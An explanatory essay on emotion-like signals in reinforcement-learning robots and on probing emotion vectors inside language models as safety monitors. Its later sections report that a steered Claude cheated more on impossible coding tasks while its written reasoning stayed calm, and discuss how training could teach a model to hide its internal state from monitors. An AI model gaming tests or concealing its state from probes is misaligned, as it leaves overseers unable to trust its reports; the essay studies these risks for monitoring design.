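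The second paper used trained models instead of people as forecasters. This is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can bypass the explanation it is supposed to use. The main result should therefore come from human volunteers. It should be based on their actual forecasts, because Schuff and colleagues found that people's sense of how predictable a system is is a poor guide to their accuracy in predicting it.

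Volunteers should give probabilities because accuracy on yes-or-no forecasts can fail to reveal noise, as it did with the two cautious robots. A well-informed forecaster would be right 74.5% of the time about either robot, but the average squared error of the forecaster's probabilities would be 0.166 for the robot with only a lower criterion and 0.177 for the one with added noise.

Researchers should also replay identical scenes to each robot to see whether it behaves the same way each time. They would have to reset f before each replay, or the fearful robot's memory would look like randomness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this repeatability "consistency" and uses "predictability" for whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail.

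Predictions for the steps just after a scare need a separate score. If a scare came only once in 1,000 steps, a volunteer who always predicted movement would be right on 99% of the other steps but miss all eleven refusals.

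## Can people read the signal, and can they trust it?

A technician who can read the delivery robot's fear variable, f, can forecast stops that surprise everyone else, but most people who share a building with a robot will never look at its internal numbers. Some researchers therefore want robots to express these signals as emotions. People already judge each other by their expressions as well as their actions. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* describes how players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could combine the two to infer how much someone cares about other people's payoffs.

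*Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (Broekens and Chetouani, 2021) applies the idea to robots that learn by trial and error. An exploring robot deliberately tries actions that it rates poorly, and its owner should leave it alone. A robot that has settled on a bad policy can look the same from the outside, but it needs correcting.

In one thought experiment, a new household robot wanders around a bedroom. The owner assumes it is lost and leads it back to the living room. If the robot had shown joy while exploring and distress when led away, the owner would have realised that it was learning and let it continue.

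The owner in this story stops intervening because the robot looks unhappy. That is fine in a bedroom, but a curious robot that expected to learn something at the top of a staircase would show the same distress when somebody pulled it back.

### Emotions from prediction errors

The robot's joy and distress come from Broekens's (2018) *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, which defines joy as a positive temporal-difference error and distress as a negative one. It defines hope and fear as the errors an agent gets when it imagines what might happen next, so both require a model of the world. Broekens says that machines built this way simulate emotions but don't feel them.

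Broekens illustrates fear with two photographs of his six-year-old son. In one, the boy is happily climbing rocks. In the other, he is looking into a ravine while his frightened mother holds him. Broekens considers the climbing more dangerous. The boy feels no fear in either place because he doesn't imagine falling, but his mother does, and she knows that children do unpredictable things. On this theory, fear depends on what the agent simulates as well as on the danger.

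The fear signal also depends on what the agent has already learned. Suppose the delivery robot values moving forward at 10. Its world model now predicts that the next step will bring a reward of −1 and lead to a landing that the robot values at −4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the anticipated error is −1 + 0.9 × (−4) − 10 = −14.6, which is strong fear. Once the robot has fully learned this, it values moving forward at −4.6. The anticipated error is then 0 and the fear disappears, although the stairs are as dangerous as before. Broekens accepts that fear fades in this way once a habit has formed. A bystander who took the absence of a fear signal to mean that the landing was safe would be wrong.

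Other definitions of fear would produce a different display at the same landing. In one system that Moerland and colleagues list, any negative value counts as fear. *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, uses fear to mean that the robot's estimates are still changing and hope to mean that they have settled.

| What "fear" measures | What the robot shows once it has learned that moving forward is bad |
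|---|---|
| An expected change for the worse | Nothing |
| A negative value | Fear |
| An unsettled estimate | Strong hope |

A person would need to know which definition the designer had chosen, and that removes much of the advantage of using a familiar emotion.

A stronger display of fear is also ambiguous, because it may reflect greater danger or only a change in how the agent plans. Broekens and Chetouani describe a simulated agent walking on a slippery slope beside a cliff. Its fear rose as it got closer to the edge, but also when it simulated more possible futures or assumed that its own future actions would be more random.

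Dai (2019), in *Human perception of an adaptive agent's fear*, asked 237 people to evaluate several ways of calculating an agent's fear. They found the fear plausible when the agent looked far ahead and assumed that it would usually take its best action but occasionally a random one. This result helps designers make fear look right to people, but people can misjudge danger, so a plausible display may be inaccurate.

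Broekens and Chetouani leave open which emotions a robot should show, and how strongly. They suggest, for instance, that people might understand a long run of negative errors better if the robot showed it as frustration rather than distress.

### The Insight signal

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, propose a simpler display that shows only how much an agent is learning. They started from 816 statements that people had made about how learning agents work and 204 about how they would teach them. People often concluded that an agent wasn't learning because it was failing or exploring. The new signal, *Insight*, is meant to correct this by marking the agent's "aha" moments:

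Insight = average of |δ| over the last N steps

Here |δ| is the size of the temporal-difference error, ignoring its sign. If the last five errors were 0, 0, −1, 0 and 0.5, Insight would be 1.5 / 5 = 0.3.

Hilpert and colleagues set five criteria for a signal of this kind:

- *Relevance*: it addresses a misunderstanding that people actually have.
- *Interpretability*: it corresponds to something people grasp intuitively.
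- *Faithfulness*: it reflects what the learning algorithm really computes.
- *Scalability*: it works for short and long tasks.
- *Generalizability*: it uses only standard parts of reinforcement learning.

The signal in Insight does well on faithfulness because its formula uses the same error that drives learning. Its interpretability is harder to establish because Insight tested the signal only in simulation, without human observers.

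The simulated robot cleaned an 8 by 8 grid. It earned 0.5 for each of two patches of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. The researchers averaged five runs of 300 episodes each, with N = 5. Insight peaked during roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rate of reward visibly improved. Later, the peak moved back from the exit towards the start, as the value of reaching the exit spread to earlier squares. A teacher who saw the early peak would have reason to be patient with a robot that still looked incompetent.

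Insight is much less useful as a warning. Hilpert and colleagues ignored the sign of the errors because they count a pleasant surprise and a disappointment as equal amounts of learning. An unexpected reward of 1 at the exit and an unexpected loss of 1 at a vase both raise Insight by 0.2. The signal also averages past errors, so it rises only after the vase has broken.

The same quantity can even be interpreted as fear. Mahajan and colleagues' agent, described earlier, used a running average of its error size to set how strongly fear made it withdraw. A robot could accurately report this number as either "insight" or "fear", and a bystander might encourage the robot if it reported insight but rescue it if it reported fear.

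Vases had the highest average Insight of anything in the grid, and the squares around them still stood out late in training. Hilpert and colleagues call this pattern "trauma-like" and suggest it could help explain why a robot avoids an empty corner. They recognise that it arises because the robot learns to avoid vases, so its estimate of them never settles. If later rewards are ignored, a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the error by a tenth at each visit. For a reward or penalty of 1, the error averages 0.90 over three visits and 0.10 over 100. The exit reward and the vase penalty are the same size, so the number of visits alone could explain why vases had a higher average Insight than the exit.

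A robot that steers around a vase has no large error to display at that moment. To warn a teacher about the vase, it would have to keep a map of its past errors.

### Do displayed emotions help people?

*Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020) provides the best evidence that an expressive robot helps people anticipate its actions. In the experiment, 23 people taught the humanoid robot iCub to point at a series of balls in the right order, using a joystick to show approval or disapproval. In one session the robot only pointed. In the other, it also reacted to the temporal-difference error with its face, looked at each ball before pointing, and moved its hand about in midair when it was uncertain.

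People began responding to the plain robot about halfway through its pointing movement. With the expressive robot, they began as soon as it looked at a ball, so they seem to have anticipated its choice. But a glance at the next ball reveals the choice without any emotion, and Matarese and Sciutti conclude that the gaze was enough.

The hesitant hand movement was less helpful. People gave negative feedback during it even when the robot was about to choose correctly, though less than when it was about to choose wrongly. Because the robot learned from this feedback, hesitating could have lowered the value it assigned to a correct choice.

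Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested emotions based on temporal-difference errors more directly. They had 61 people teach a small humanoid robot the words for red, green and blue. The person named a colour, the robot changed its eye colour, and the person told it whether it was right. One group taught a robot without emotions. The second group's robot expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through posture and speech, and the third group's robot also said which colour it was hopeful or fearful about.

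The robot learned equally fast in all three groups, and people taught it in much the same way. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the plain one.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens think the task was unsuitable. People could easily follow the robot's progress without help, and its fear of red gave them no reason to teach it differently. They also controlled every step, so they never had to intervene. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, but it is reasonable. They recommend a task too complex to follow by eye, with a robot that acts partly on its own and emotions that show people how to help. A robot approaching a stairwell on its own would be a better test, since a visible sign of fear could give somebody time to stop it.

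Angelopoulos and colleagues asked 28 people to teach a robot a secret code of two coloured balls. All of them saw the robot react to their feedback with joy or sadness, and half also saw it express fear or hope while it chose. In the group that saw fear and hope, 75% thought the robot had learned from their feedback, compared with 50% in the other group, and 78% thought it understood what to do next, compared with 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

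Plain displays may work just as well. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes an experiment in which people who taught a robot during a chair assembly task found it easier to understand and more trustworthy when a monitor, or a headset and vibrating wristband, showed what it had learned. But in a study described in *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, the robot Pepper's gestures and a tablet display of its vocabulary did not significantly increase transparency.

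None of these experiments compared an emotional display with a plain readout of the same variable, and none measured how accurately people predicted the robot's behavior. Several measured how people felt about the robot instead, which can be misleading because people may like an expressive robot for reasons unrelated to how well they understand it. Broekens and Chetouani cite an experiment in which people preferred an expressive robot that made a mistake to a more efficient robot that didn't communicate. Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may trust a robot too much if it seems to have emotions, and that a designer could use displays of distress to manipulate them.

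### Reading emotion inside a language model

Researchers can measure a language model's internal activity with a *probe* instead of relying on a display. A probe calculates how strongly the model's activations point in the direction of an emotion vector. With the simplified fear vector from the building-inspection example, (2, 0, −2), activations of (4, 2, 3) give a reading of 4 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 3 × (−2) = 2, while activations of (6, 2, 1) give 10. Unlike steering, a probe leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a developer could run it on every reply. According to The Decoder, Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning of harmful behaviour.

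A high reading means the model's current activations resemble its activations on the texts researchers used to build the vector. The resemblance may come from the emotion or from something that tends to accompany it. Anthropic tried to remove these other influences from its vectors, but concedes the vectors probably still reflect some quirks of the stories used to build them.

*World Properties without World Models* repeated the procedure with new stories. Vectors built from the stories were 6 to 28 percentage points more accurate at identifying emotions than vectors for the emotion words alone, but the word vectors still recovered much of the same information. A "desperate" probe may therefore respond partly to words such as "eviction" and "bankrupt", regardless of who uses them.

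A probe can also detect an emotion correctly and still give a misleading warning. The Decoder reports that Claude's "angry" vector activated when a user asked for help making a product more engaging for young, low-income people who spent heavily on it. The model was working out why the request was harmful. The "afraid" vector rose with the dose of Tylenol, where concern was appropriate. An alarm that treated either reading as a sign of misconduct would have flagged the model for correctly recognising a problem.

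A monitor also has to identify whose emotion it is reading. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. This could help a monitor distinguish a desperate user from a desperate assistant. But the current speaker's emotion vectors overlap with those from stories about other people, so a request for a sad story might still trigger an alarm.

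A probe reading taken just before Claude replies predicts the reply's emotional content, so a monitor could act before the user saw a word. However, that result comes from only eight prompts and the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply, and it concerns the reply's tone, not whether the model was about to do something wrong.

Even a very accurate probe would raise many false alarms if misconduct were rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 involves misconduct, and a probe flags 90% of those replies and 1% of the rest. Its d' would be 3.6, far higher than anything in the earthquake study. In a million replies, it would flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Reviewers could still use such a probe to choose which 1% of replies to examine first, but a developer couldn't let it shut the model down on its own.

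Moderately strengthening the unsafe-code feature in Claude Mythos Preview sometimes made the model more likely to take the forbidden action, while strengthening it further mostly prevented that action. If the feature's natural activity works the same way, a moderate reading is more worrying than a high one. An alarm set to go off only at high readings would then go off mostly when the model was about to refuse.

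### Does training a model to stay calm teach it to hide?

When researchers steered Claude toward desperation in the impossible coding tasks, it cheated more, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm. Someone who read only the text would have missed the warning, while a probe could have caught it. Because the desperation was added, this shows that calm text can accompany a desperate state, but not how often that happens without steering.

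According to The Decoder, Anthropic also argues that developers should let models express emotional states, because training a model to suppress them could teach it a form of deception. Such training usually scores what the model writes. If a developer penalises desperate language, the model can improve its score just as much by writing calmly while still desperate as by becoming less desperate.

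So training could plausibly teach a model to conceal its state, but it is less clear that this would make the model deceptive in general. A waiter who has learned to hide his irritation from rude customers isn't therefore likely to lie about the bill. Anthropic's argument needs evidence that a model that learns to hide emotion in its tone would also hide things like test results.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether training a model to suppress emotion reduces the emotion or only hides it. The steering result shows that a model's text and internal state can diverge, but suppression training didn't cause that divergence. Soligo and colleagues' training nearly eliminated Gemma's frustrated responses, which could mean either less frustration or better concealment.

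The Decoder also reports that the later stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training made vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and those such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Training can therefore change the model's internal activity as well as its wording, which is some evidence against the view that it only teaches the model to conceal its internal states. But the vectors partly reflect the emotion of the text the model is about to write, so a lower reading may mean only that the coming reply is calmer.

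Researchers could test this by giving a model the impossible coding tasks before and after training it to write calmly:

| Desperate text | "Desperate" vector | Cheating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Training reduced the problem itself |
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model conceals its state |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | The probe no longer detects what drives the cheating |

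The last outcome would be the worst for a developer who relies on monitoring, because the text and the probe would both look reassuring. Training a model directly to produce low probe readings would make this outcome more likely, much as a fear penalty can teach the delivery robot to turn its sensor to the wall. A developer who uses a probe as an alarm should keep its readings out of the training objective.

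If researchers encourage a model to express distress, it can learn to write "I'm worried about this" whenever a task looks difficult, whatever its internal state, so they would still need to compare what it writes with what it does.

### Logged scores and diffuse modulators

A fear-like signal is easier to check when the designer keeps it separate from the rest of the agent. Suppose the delivery robot records "f = 0.62, stopping threshold 0.50, open drop 1.8 metres ahead" each time it stops. A technician can measure the distance to the drop, recalculate f and confirm that the robot stops whenever f exceeds 0.50. The technician can also work out from the log how many of last month's stops a threshold of 0.70 would have prevented.

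The record is more useful if it includes what the agent feared, as when the robot in the colour experiment reported which colour it feared. An agent that computes fear by simulating the future could save the simulated fall that triggered the fear. A technician could then see that the robot had simulated slipping on a landing that now has a railing.

A *diffuse modulator*, such as a fear vector added to a model's activations, is harder to audit because it can change how the agent describes its surroundings before it decides. An inspector who wanted to know why Zhou's steered model gave a building a red tag would normally start with the report, but the steering had already influenced it. Logging the steering strength wouldn't help much, since it was the same for every building.

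A designer could deal with this by also running the model without steering and saving both reports. An inspector could then see which cracks appeared only in the steered report, but the computation would roughly double. Another option, which takes less computation, is to have an unsteered model describe the building and a separate program score the danger, then combine the two into a tag with a fixed rule.

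Keeping fear out of the description might lose some benefit, since steering had most of its effect at that stage. But steering's advantage over lowering the threshold for a red tag was small enough that it could be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to accept altered reports.

A separate score can also mislead if it doesn't control the agent's behaviour. The robot's main network might recognise stairs from the camera image and stop regardless of f, but the log would still make it seem that f caused the stop. A technician can check by replaying the same camera images with f set to 0. If the robot still stops in the same places, something other than f is causing it to stop.

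Engineers could try a similar test on a language model by removing the "desperate" direction from its activations and seeing whether it still cheats. The result would be harder to interpret, because changing one direction can affect many other things. In Zhou's study, even subtracting fear raised the hazard scores in the reports.
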